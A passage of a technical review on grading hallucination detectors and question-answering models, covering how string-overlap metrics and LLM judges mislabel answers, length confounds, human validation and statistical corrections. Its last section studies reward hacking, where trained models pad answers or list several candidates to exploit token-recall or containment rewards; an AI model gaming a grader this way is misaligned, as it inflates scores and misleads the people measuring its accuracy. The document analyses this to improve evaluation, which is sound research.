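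ROUGE labels don't inflate every score, since three of the six detectors did better under the judge on TriviaQA with Llama. They also change which detector ranks first, which is arguably more serious. Semantic entropy was the best detector on all six combinations of model and dataset under the judge, but on only one under ROUGE. A researcher using the ROUGE labels would usually have picked eRank, a detector that the study introduced and then reported as a negative result.

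The two graders disagreed most about Mistral, which often did not follow the instruction to be brief. ROUGE accepted 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers and the judge accepted 39.0%. Adding five sample answers to the prompt narrowed the gap, with ROUGE accepting 20.9% and the judge 35.8%. It also reduced the differences in AUROC for most detectors, presumably because the answers became more like the references.

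None of the more than 200 AUROCs in the study's full tables is below 0.5, even though several detectors were close to guessing, so the study may have reversed a detector's scores whenever that raised the AUROC. Mistral's perplexity tends to be lower for longer answers, so flagging high perplexity should have worked badly against labels that reject long answers. If the study did reverse the perplexity scores, the AUROC of 0.852 means that low perplexity went with a "hallucination" label, the opposite of how a detector would normally use it.

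### Answer length as a detector

With ROUGE labels, answer length alone predicted hallucinations better than any of the six detectors on five of the six combinations. This result is largely circular, because ROUGE-L scores fall as answers get longer. Answers of more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right.

A repetition experiment supports the same point. The study duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, and recomputed the AUROC. It rose from 0.852 to 0.935 on NQ-Open with one repetition and to 0.964 with four. The study doesn't name the detector, but the starting figures on two of the three datasets match perplexity's. Repetition can also change the labels directly. "It is Paris" has a ROUGE-L of 0.5 against "Paris", but saying it twice lowers the score to 0.29, so a correct answer is labelled a hallucination.

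Length also has some value as a detector when the judge labels the answers, because the answers it marks wrong tend to be longer. The study concludes that length can rival or exceed sophisticated detectors, including semantic entropy. The results support this for most of the detectors, but only weakly for semantic entropy, which length beat once and tied once in 36 comparisons across both kinds of prompt, three measures of length and six combinations.

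Answer length may work as a detector partly because the study labels refusals as hallucinations. Llama refused 19% of the NQ-Open questions when the prompt included sample answers, and a refusal is usually longer than a name or a date.

### What the human check supports

Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers to test the two graders. The reported agreement with their labels was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. The study deliberately selected answers on which the graders conflicted, so these figures don't describe ordinary answers.

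The appendix implies that all 200 were conflicts, but the results rule this out. Both graders flagged 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong, which would be impossible if they had disagreed every time. All the published figures fit the following counts if "agreement" means Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| | Judge | ROUGE |
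|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, out of 70 | 67 | 67 |
| Right answers flagged, out of 130 | 24 | 100 |
| Precision (share of flagged answers that were wrong) | 0.736 | 0.401 |
| Recall (share of wrong answers flagged) | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Plain agreement with people | 86.5% | 48.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.723 | 0.142 |

The study's text contradicts itself about ROUGE. Its precision is extremely low according to the abstract, but high according to the section on the human check, which adds that ROUGE misses many hallucinations. The table supports the abstract, since ROUGE missed only three wrong answers but flagged 100 right ones. The judge was much better but still flagged 18% of the right answers in this sample.

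Low word overlap was also a weak sign of hallucination in the dataset that Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built for *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They selected questions where a large model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, expecting many hallucinations, then added answers from two other models. Human annotators marked only 35% of the answers in the finished dataset as hallucinated. The models answered from supplied documents, so the share might differ for answers from memory.

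### When the grader and the detector make related errors

Random grading errors should make a good detector look worse. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the effect for errors that are unrelated to the detector's scores. Let *a* be the share of accepted answers that are really right and *b* the share of rejected answers that are really wrong. Their result simplifies to:

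measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*a* + *b* − 1)

Suppose half the answers are right and the grader mislabels a random 10% of the right answers and a random 10% of the wrong ones. Then 90% of the answers labelled right are right, 90% of those labelled wrong are wrong, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74. Every detector's AUROC moves toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so with enough answers the ranking stays the same.

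The formula shows that random error can't explain the Mistral results. If the judge's labels were right, 61.0% of the NQ-Open answers were wrong. ROUGE rejected 92.2%, so at most 66% of its rejections were correct. If ROUGE's errors were random, semantic entropy's score would have fallen from 0.729 under the judge to at most 0.65 under ROUGE, but it rose to 0.836.

A detector's measured performance can rise like this when the grader's errors are correlated with the detector's scores, often because both depend on answer length. Suppose a detector only counts words, and whether an answer is true is unrelated to its length. The detector's true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader accepts every answer of up to five words and rejects every longer one, the measured AUROC is 1.

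Many real detectors also depend on answer length. One of the simplest scores an answer by its probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a 12-token answer 0.28, so the longer one looks less certain even though the model was equally sure of each token. In *The Illusion of Progress*, EigenScore's correlation with length was above 0.8 for both Llama and Mistral, while semantic entropy's was 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral.

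Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with seven graders, four models of about 7 billion parameters and four datasets. Changing only the grader changed how the detectors ranked. Answer length, used as a detector, did well under graders based on word overlap or embeddings but came last under the two model-based graders, an LLM judge and a smaller model trained to compare texts. These two graders also agreed most closely with human judgments of 450 answers, each rated by four annotators.

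This supports the explanation but differs from the finding that length remains useful when a judge labels the answers. The prompts may explain some of the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one complete sentence, so the answers they received probably varied less in length.

They also considered ROUGE-L recall, which, like token recall, doesn't fall when the response gets longer. It agreed with people less than the model-based graders did. Like containment, it also accepts lists of candidates that include the right answer.

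### Judges can depend on length too

Replacing ROUGE with an LLM judge reduces the problem but may not remove it. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, people labelled 900 answers from three small models, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference or included any false detail. When told to flag every claim that the reference didn't support, the LLM judge GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral 7B answers that people considered free of hallucinations. It flagged 40 of them when told to flag only contradictions and false details.

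A judge that flags any addition tends to penalize longer answers, much as ROUGE does, because they contain more additions. When the researchers removed the extra material from a set of answers, the share of good answers flagged under the first prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

Even with the better prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Part of this difference is probably because long answers are harder to judge, since the two annotators also agreed less on the longest answers, which the length limit had cut off. But judge errors concentrated in long answers can raise or lower the measured performance of a detector whose scores depend on answer length.

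ROUGE did worse in the same comparison. The thresholds that best matched human labels were only 0.03 to 0.07 and gave kappas of 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.81 between the two annotators. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) still uses a threshold of 0.5, but also reports results with labels based on embedding similarity. These labels are a useful addition, but they may also depend on length.

### How to test for the problem

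The quickest way to check the labels is to see whether they imply a plausible accuracy for the model. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on two compressed models with 3 billion parameters. All four scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on TruthfulQA, where responses were graded by their word overlap with the listed answers. The resulting labels imply that the models were about 60% accurate, while published figures for similar models are below 30%. Mittal and Mittal therefore blame the grader for the detectors' low scores, which seems reasonable.

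Their other result looks doubtful by the same test. The detectors scored 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA, where the grader used exact match and token F1, which the authors take as evidence that the detectors work. But these labels imply accuracies of only 6.0% and 2.5%, whereas Llama 3.1 8B scored 59% by ROUGE and 71% by the judge in *The Illusion of Progress*. The smaller models are weaker, but probably not by that much. The grader may have rejected many right answers for their wording or length, which could have inflated the detectors' scores. With only 12 and 5 answers marked correct, the scores are also very noisy.

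The next check is to score answer length alone as a detector, using the same answers and labels. If length does nearly as well as the detector under test, the evaluator should compare answers of similar length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) divides answers into five length groups and computes AUROC within each. This doesn't work if most answers reach a length limit, as 99.45% of one model's answers did on one of the paper's datasets.

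*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) instead matches hallucinated and correct answers by length. After matching, length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. A detector that still does well on the matched set must be using something besides length. But matching also removes any real tendency for wrong answers to be longer, so its score may understate how useful the detector is in practice.

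Evaluators can also check whether mistakes vary with length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares two detectors, one that uses a model's internal state and one that is an external LLM judge. The judge's mistakes had a correlation of 0.173 with text length, while no feature the paper examined had a correlation above 0.091 in absolute value with the internal-state detector's mistakes. Evaluators can do the same calculation for a grader if people have labelled some of the answers.

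Repeating the test with other graders helps to catch causes besides length. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a researcher could gain by choosing a favourable grader. With results averaged over several LLM judges, a detector based on the least probable token was among the top three of 14 in 12.5% of tests. Picking the grader that suited it best raised this to 50%.

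They recommend averaging the AUROC over several judges and prompts. With a single judge, the AUROC's standard deviation reached 0.04, as large as many of the differences between detectors. Using four judges roughly halved it. They also suggest using tasks with exact checks, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests.

The judge and the detector should also be different models where possible. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model for both could inflate the detector's score, because the model may make the same mistakes in both roles. Training a detector on a judge's labels carries a similar risk, as *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) acknowledges. The paper reports that its judge agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 TruthfulQA answers. That figure excludes 147 answers that the judge first called hallucinated and then accepted on a second look, which were probably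 among the hardest to grade.

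## Checking a grader against people and correcting the rate

A grader that works well on one model's answers may do badly on another's, so an evaluator can't rely on error rates from somebody else's test. The way to find out is to have people grade some of the same answers:

1. Draw a sample of each model's answers, including some that the grader accepted and some that it rejected.
2. Write guidelines for applying the benchmark's equivalence rule.
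3. Have two people label each answer blind.
4. Settle their disagreements.
5. Estimate the false-accept and false-reject rates separately for each model.
6. Use those rates to correct each model's score.

### Collecting the labels

In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how the UK's AI Security Institute checks its graders against people. When a new system is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar model family, experts typically grade 50 of its answers for each evaluation. That is enough to spot a serious problem but too few to correct a score. For example, if 20 of the 50 answers are wrong and the grader accepts two of them, the 95% interval for its false-accept rate runs from about 3% to 30%.

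Sampling accepted and rejected answers separately matters most when a model does well. If the grader accepts 95% of the answers, a random sample of 100 contains only about five rejections, too few to show whether the grader's rejections are correct.

The annotators' guidelines can be short. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, told annotators to reject answers less specific than the reference, to allow extra information unless it was wrong, and to ignore padding. Annotators who weren't sure could mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" for review. The judge's prompt should contain the same rules, because otherwise the comparison mixes grading errors with differences in the rules. A pilot also helps. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, ran one with 350 tasks and required 80% accuracy before the main round.

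In blind labelling, two people each see the question, the reference and one answer, but not the model's name, the grader's verdict or each other's labels. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) used a similar setup, with one anonymised answer at a time. A third person can decide the cases on which the first two disagree. The evaluator should record how often they disagree, since no grader can agree with people much better than people agree with one another.

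Sampling by verdict has a catch. Suppose a judge accepts 716 of a model's 1,000 answers, and people check 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones:

| | Accepted by the judge | Rejected by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 716 | 284 |
| Checked | 100 | 100 |
| Right, among those checked | 80 | 8 |
| Wrong, among those checked | 20 | 92 |
| Right, estimated for all answers | 573 | 23 |
| Wrong, estimated for all answers | 143 | 261 |

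Each checked answer in the accepted column represents 7.16 answers, and each one in the rejected column represents 2.84. With those weights, the judge accepts 143 of 404 wrong answers, or 35%, and rejects 23 of 596 right ones, or 4%. Without the weights, the false-accept rate would be 20 of 112, or 18%, about half the true figure.

### What agreement and kappa leave out

Many papers report only how often the grader agreed with people. If 95% of a model's answers are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time, even though it never catches an error.

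F1 has the same weakness when right answers are the positive class. *EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about company emails, reports an F1 of 0.98 for its judge against human evaluation on 200 generations. If 192 of the 200 answers were right, a judge that accepted all of them would also score 0.98.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

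Chance agreement is what two graders would reach if each kept its own share of "correct" verdicts but assigned them at random. For the judge that accepts everything, a kappa of 0 is more informative than the 95% raw agreement, because chance agreement is also 95%.

But kappa also depends on how many answers are right. A judge that accepts 96% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones will agree with people 93.6% of the time on a model that is 60% accurate, giving a kappa of 0.87. On a model that is 95% accurate, a judge with the same error rates has a higher agreement, 95.7%, but a lower kappa, 0.66.

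Agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions in real data too. *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests how models adapt to context, compares the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They agreed on 90.8% of outcomes in the main dataset and 83.7% in a second experiment, but kappa was lower in the main dataset (0.453 against 0.491) because chance agreement was higher there. The figures imply chance agreement of about 83% in the main dataset and 68% in the second experiment.

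Kappa also doesn't show whether a grader's errors cancel out. Suppose two judges grade the same 100 answers, of which 60 are right:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| False rejects | 8 | 0 |
| False accepts | 8 | 10 |
| Agreement with people | 84% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Measured accuracy | 60% | 70% |

Judge B looks better on both agreement measures, but its score is 10 points too high, while judge A's is exactly right. This is a good reason to check bias separately from reliability, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen do by comparing, for each source, the share of answers experts mark correct with the share the grader marks correct.

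### High agreement, wrong scores

Thakur and colleagues had 11 language models and two string-matching rules grade nine models' answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. The task was easy for people. Three annotators labelled 1,200 answers, and each agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time on average. Yet some graders that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers gave scores more than 10 points away from the human scores.

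These are the accuracies that people and four of the graders gave to four of the models:

| Model being graded | People | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 56.5% | 59.0% | 64.8% | 74.8% | 46.3% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 60.8% | 56.5% | 60.5% | 72.0% | 44.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 83.8% | 82.5% | 85.0% | 90.5% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 92.3% | 96.3% | 70.0% |

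Thakur and colleagues say that the best judges' scores differ from people's by up to 5 points. But in their results, Llama 3.1 70B, acting as a judge, scored Llama 2 13B chat about 8 points higher than people did. Its errors on the other three models compared here were below 1.5 points, so an average over the models would have made the 8-point error hard to see.

All four graders also ranked Llama 2 13B chat above Mistral 7B instruct, whereas people ranked it below. The graders may share a weakness, but the human score could also be inaccurate. Only one person labelled each of the remaining answers, because the three annotators had agreed so well. A second label would have shown whether the first annotator was unusually strict.

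A judge's false-accept rate varies partly because models make different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of a Llama 2 model's answers that named the wrong entity, but only 34% of its answers that were too vague. This judge will therefore inflate the score of a model that tends to answer vaguely more than that of a model that tends to name the wrong entity.

A grader needs less accuracy to rank models than to score them. Containment scored every model at least 10 points too low, but it ranked all nine in the same order as people did, except for one adjacent pair.

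Thakur and colleagues prefer a related measure, Scott's pi, because kappa does not fully penalize a judge for being lenient overall. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each grader's own share of "correct" verdicts, while pi uses the average of the two shares. The change is sensible but small, and judge B above would still score 0.78, ahead of judge A.

They also ran a simple test that needs no labels. They had the judges grade one of the listed reference answers, then "Yes", "Sure" and a copy of the question. Some judges rejected the reference answer or accepted "Sure", so it makes sense to run this test before paying annotators.

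### Comparing judges with the people themselves

Han and colleagues tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers, each labelled by three annotators as wrong, partly right or right. The first test required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges passed. Correlation alone is a weak test, because a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low can still correlate almost perfectly with the human scores.

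In the second test, a judge passed if its kappa with the human annotators was no more than one standard deviation below their average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. Twenty-seven judges passed.

Human agreement is a sensible standard, but the cut-off is less precise than it looks. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, and in the published results Mixtral-8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754, although Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753.

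Four of the 27 judges agreed with people unusually well, which Han and colleagues say could reflect either greater reliability or a loss of nuance. High agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they grade better than people, because a judge that always gave the majority verdict would agree with individual annotators more than they agree with one another. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of errors, so a judge that passes an agreement test may still need its scores corrected.

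### Deriving the correction

The correction uses sensitivity, which is one minus the false-reject rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false-accept rate. Rearranging the earlier identity for measured accuracy gives:

- measured accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)
- measured accuracy = true accuracy × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity
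- true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call the last line the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose two models are both 60% accurate. One is terse and the other verbose, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.96 for both. Its specificity is 0.90 for the terse model but only 0.65 for the verbose one, perhaps because wrong answers are harder to spot in long text. The terse model scores 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61.6%, and the verbose one 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 71.6%. The correction removes the false 10-point lead:

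- terse: (0.616 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.516 / 0.86 = 60%
- verbose: (0.716 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.366 / 0.61 = 60%

The correction works only if it uses separate error rates for each model. Using the average specificity of 0.775 for both would give "corrected" scores of 53.2% and 66.8%, and the false lead would grow to 13.6 points.

### How much the interval widens

The error rates are themselves estimates. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as:

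- variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*m*₀ + *t*² *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m*₁] / (*s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the measured accuracy on *n* answers and *t* is the corrected accuracy. The specificity *s*₀ comes from *m*₀ wrong answers with human labels, and the sensitivity *s*₁ from *m*₁ right ones. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance to each side. (For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate.)

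Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers from each model, and people and the judge both grade another 200 drawn at random, of which 120 are right:

| Estimate | Terse model | Verbose model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 61.6% ± 3.0 | 71.6% ± 2.8 |
| Corrected, if the error rates were known exactly | 60% ± 3.5 | 60% ± 4.6 |
| Corrected, with error rates from the 200 labels | 60% ± 5.3 | 60% ± 8.9 |
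| The 200 human labels alone | 60% ± 6.8 | 60% ± 6.8 |

The raw scores have the narrowest intervals, but the verbose model's interval excludes the true value. That model's corrected score is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, Lee and colleagues also found that none of seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected result to beat the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

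Evaluators can also get the interval by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects the output of a classifier with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. It redraws both the data and the two error rates 10,000 times, applies the formula each time and reports the middle 95% of the results. When the measured share is below the false-accept rate, the formula gives a negative number, which the paper replaces with zero.

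### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general method that doesn't need separate error rates. It measures how far the judge's average is from people's on the labelled answers, then subtracts that difference from the judge's score on the rest:

- corrected score = judge's score on all other answers − (judge's score on the labelled sample − people's score on the labelled sample)

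If the judge accepts 71.5% of the verbose model's labelled answers and people accept 60%, the judge's rate is 11.5 points too high. Subtracting that from the judge's overall score of 71.6% gives a corrected score of 60.1%. The labelled answers have to be a random sample, or the evaluator has to weight them to correct for how they were selected.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example above, the intervals shrink to ±4.6 points for the terse model and ±6.1 for the verbose one. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and weights the judge's verdicts by how informative they are. It narrows the intervals to ±4.2 and ±5.4, so even the weaker judge adds information to the 200 labels.

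The older formula has the advantage that it still works if the labelled answers come from an easier or harder set of questions, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation. Suppose the labels for the terse model came from questions that it gets right 90% of the time. The judge would accept 87.4% of those answers, 2.6 points too few. Prediction-powered inference would add those 2.6 points to the 61.6% on the harder questions and report 64.2%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 60%.

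That advantage makes it tempting to label one model's answers and reuse the error rates for others. Fiedler shows how badly this can go. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
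| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse. The PPI++ estimate had the right direction, but its interval still excluded the true lead. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, with sensitivity plus specificity minus one at only 0.09. With a judge that poor, the evaluator should find a better one or have people grade more answers.

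For a hallucination rate, the correction has to allow for answers that the grader marks as not attempted. Lee and colleagues extend their formula to several verdicts by using a table of how often the grader gives each verdict to each true type of answer, but estimating every entry takes many labels. Prediction-powered inference is simpler because it can correct the share of wrong answers directly. Suppose the grader marks 25% of all answers wrong, and on the labelled sample it marks 24% wrong where people mark 30%. Adding the 6-point difference gives a corrected rate of 31%. To find the share of attempted answers that are wrong, the evaluator can correct the wrong and attempted shares of all answers, then divide the first by the second.

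### What to report

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes automated evaluations as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI capabilities. But there is no settled standard for reporting them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asks for comments on a draft guide, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". For a truthfulness score, a report should state at least:

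- the grader and its exact version, or the code if it is a string rule
- the full prompts for the judge and the tested model, including the settings and how a script reads the verdict
- how the grader treats refusals, hedges and candidate lists, and which formula gives the hallucination rate
- the false-accept and false-reject rates for each model, with intervals and the number of labelled answers
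- the raw scores alongside any corrected ones, with the method of correction
- the scores that a second grader gives to the same answers

Fiedler adds that the report should specify which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover and make a weaker claim when the judge's error rates clearly differ between the models.

The second grader is most useful if it tends to make different mistakes from the first. Containment works well alongside an LLM judge because it takes little compute and its mistakes are mostly rejections of right answers, whereas most of the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. If the two graders rank the models differently, the answers the graders disagree on are the best ones for people to check next.

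## Training a model against a grader

A grader's measured error rates apply to the answers a model gives now. If developers train the model on that grader's verdicts, its answers will shift toward whatever the grader accepts, and those error rates may no longer apply.

Models are usually trained against a grader with reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question several times, the grader gives each answer a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Training can therefore make any kind of wrong or evasive answer more common if the grader accepts it.

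### What each grader pays for a list

Suppose a model has three candidate answers to a question, each one word long, with chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 of being right. At most one of them is right. The model can give its best candidate or list the best *k*. If *S* is the sum of the chances of the candidates it gives, the expected reward is:

- containment: *S*
- exact match: *S* for one candidate, 0 for more than one
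- token F1: 2*S* / (*k* + 1)

The F1 formula holds because a list that includes the right answer shares one word with the reference, and the lengths of the list and the reference add up to *k* + 1 words. A list without the right answer scores 0.

| Response | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Probably" and the best candidate | 0 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
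| Best two, with a comma | 0 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Best two, with "or" | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| All three, with commas | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Containment pays more for every extra candidate, and exact match pays nothing for a list. F1 pays for the second candidate here but not for the third. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of the first two candidates, the second one pays when:

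- 2(*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 3 > *p*₁
- *p*₂ > *p*₁ / 2

Under F1, a second candidate is worth adding if its chance of being correct is more than half the first's. A third is worth adding only if its chance is more than a third of the first two combined, or 0.23 here.

F1 also favours lists separated only by commas, because normalisation deletes commas but keeps "or", which counts as an extra word. With one-word answers, "Peking or Nanjing" therefore never scores higher on average than the likelier city alone. With two-word answers, joining the best two with "or" would break even at 0.40.

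Converting a graded score into a pass or fail can make the problem worse. A popular rule accepts any answer with a ROUGE-L score above 0.3. Under this rule, a bare list of up to five one-word candidates passes if it includes the right one, so it earns the same reward as it would under containment.

An LLM judge that follows the revised SimpleQA rule gives no credit for a list of candidate answers without a preferred one, but it grades an answer the same with or without the word "probably". Training a model on its verdicts would not reward listing candidates without choosing one, or adding or dropping expressions of doubt.

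These figures show which responses are rewarded, but a model doesn't always learn to give them. Training can only reinforce responses that the model already sometimes produces, and many training setups restrict the format of the answer. Lists can also be the intended output, as in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), which trains models to give a set number of distinct candidates. When a question has one right answer, the reward depends on whether any candidate matches it, as it does under containment, but readers know that the output contains several guesses.

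### Three rewards for one search model

Song and colleagues compared the three string rules as rewards. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base once with each, on questions that take several steps and a search engine to answer. In the exact-match and containment runs, an accepted answer earned 1 and a rejected one −1. The third run used the F1 score itself as the reward. These are the average scores on three datasets:

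| Reward in training | Exact match | Containment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 36.3 | 39.7 | 3.4 |
| Containment | 50.5 | 59.5 | 9.0 |
| Token F1 | 53.0 | 60.6 | 7.6 |

The exact-match reward led to shorter responses and the worst scores, even on exact match. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions. But nearly all of the shortfall was on two of the datasets. On HotpotQA, the model trained on exact match had a containment score of 62.0, compared with 65.0 and 65.4 for the other two models. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it had 29.0, compared with 59.2 and 63.6. There was only one run per reward, so the shortfall could be due to a training run that went wrong.

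The containment reward often produced long responses with extraneous text, but the final scores show little sign of them. If the trained model had regularly listed candidates or padded its answers, many answers would have contained the reference without matching it, and the gap between the two scores would be wide. The gap was 9.0 points, only 1.4 more than after training on F1.

The format rules are a likely reason. They allowed only a short final answer between the answer tags, and a response that broke them lost 2 points, twice what a right answer could earn. Song and colleagues tightened them repeatedly during development, partly in response to the long answers. The comparison therefore shows that a strict format can keep a containment reward under control, but it gives little evidence of what the reward would do without one.

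### Conflicting results on token F1

Two later studies disagree about whether F1 is a better reward than exact match. Both compared F1 with the exact-match reward used in Search-R1, a method for training a model to answer questions using search.

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on F1 made answers slightly longer than training on exact match. Their average length over the first 250 training steps was 2.85, against 2.42 with exact match. The derivation predicts this, but the extra length could come from fuller names as easily as from second candidates, and the paper doesn't report which. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on F1 also scored lower than the one trained on exact match, both on exact match (39.1% against 42.2%) and on F1 (47.1 against 49.6). With a 3-billion-parameter model, the differences were under one point.

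The F1 run deteriorated because the model increasingly stopped giving any answer, even though a guess has some chance of earning points and a missing answer has none. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed roughly stable rather than rising, which suggests it wasn't just skipping the ones it would get wrong. Xu and colleagues then subtracted 0.1 for a response without an answer and 0.1 for one without a search. This prevented the collapse, and the model reached 42.9% on exact match and 52.5 on F1, ahead of the model trained on exact match.

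*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) compares three rewards for training a model with 0.8 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each. Training with the exact-match reward gave the worst results with every seed, even when the final test was also graded by exact match. The other two rewards were based on F1 and differed only in whether a well-formatted wrong answer earned 0.1. Neither caused training to collapse. The best of the nine runs raised average exact match from 9.2% to 35.2%.

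Partial credit may help a weak model by giving its answers different scores, regardless of whether any are equivalent to the reference. The training algorithm learns from score differences between answers to the same question. If a small model gives five answers and none matches the reference exactly, all five score 0 under exact match and the model learns nothing from that question. F1 can still give a higher score to an answer that shares a word with the reference than to one that doesn't.

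Exact match therefore seems a poor reward for very small models, but the evidence for 7-billion-parameter models is mixed. None of the three studies reports how many final answers name more than one candidate, although anyone with the saved responses could count them.

### Padding, then enumeration

The clearest report of a model learning to list answers comes from Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MASKSEARCH*, who trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search and answer. They tried three rewards:

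1. Token recall, which ignores extra words.
2. Token recall minus a penalty for long answers.
3. The verdict of an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, as 0 or 1.

With token recall as the reward, the model added a lot of irrelevant information and its answers became much longer. The length penalty shortened them considerably, but the model still exploited the reward by listing possible answers.

The penalty's formula makes this unsurprising. With *m* for the length of the answer and *r* for the length of the reference, it is:

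- penalty = 0.2 × log₂(*m* / 8*r*), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.8

An answer can be eight times as long as the reference before the length penalty applies. If the reference is one word, a list of eight one-word candidates isn't penalised, and a list of 16 loses 0.2. In the example above, listing all three candidates would still earn 0.90, because the penalty is meant for padding and a list that short doesn't trigger it. Starting the penalty at the length of the reference would discourage more lists but would also penalise correct answers that are worded more fully.

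On a development set scored by an LLM judge, the model trained with the judge reward did 34.71 and 19.48 points better than the models trained with the other two rewards. The judge is prompted to mark a response wrong if it lists several answers, which removes the incentive to list them. It accepts a hedged response that commits to the right answer.

Wu and colleagues observed the enumeration but don't say how common it was. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters supplied both the reward and the score, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. The paper's main results still use token recall, which its own experiment showed a model could inflate. Training on the judge's verdicts removes the direct incentive to inflate recall, but a method that happens to produce longer answers would still have an advantage in those results.

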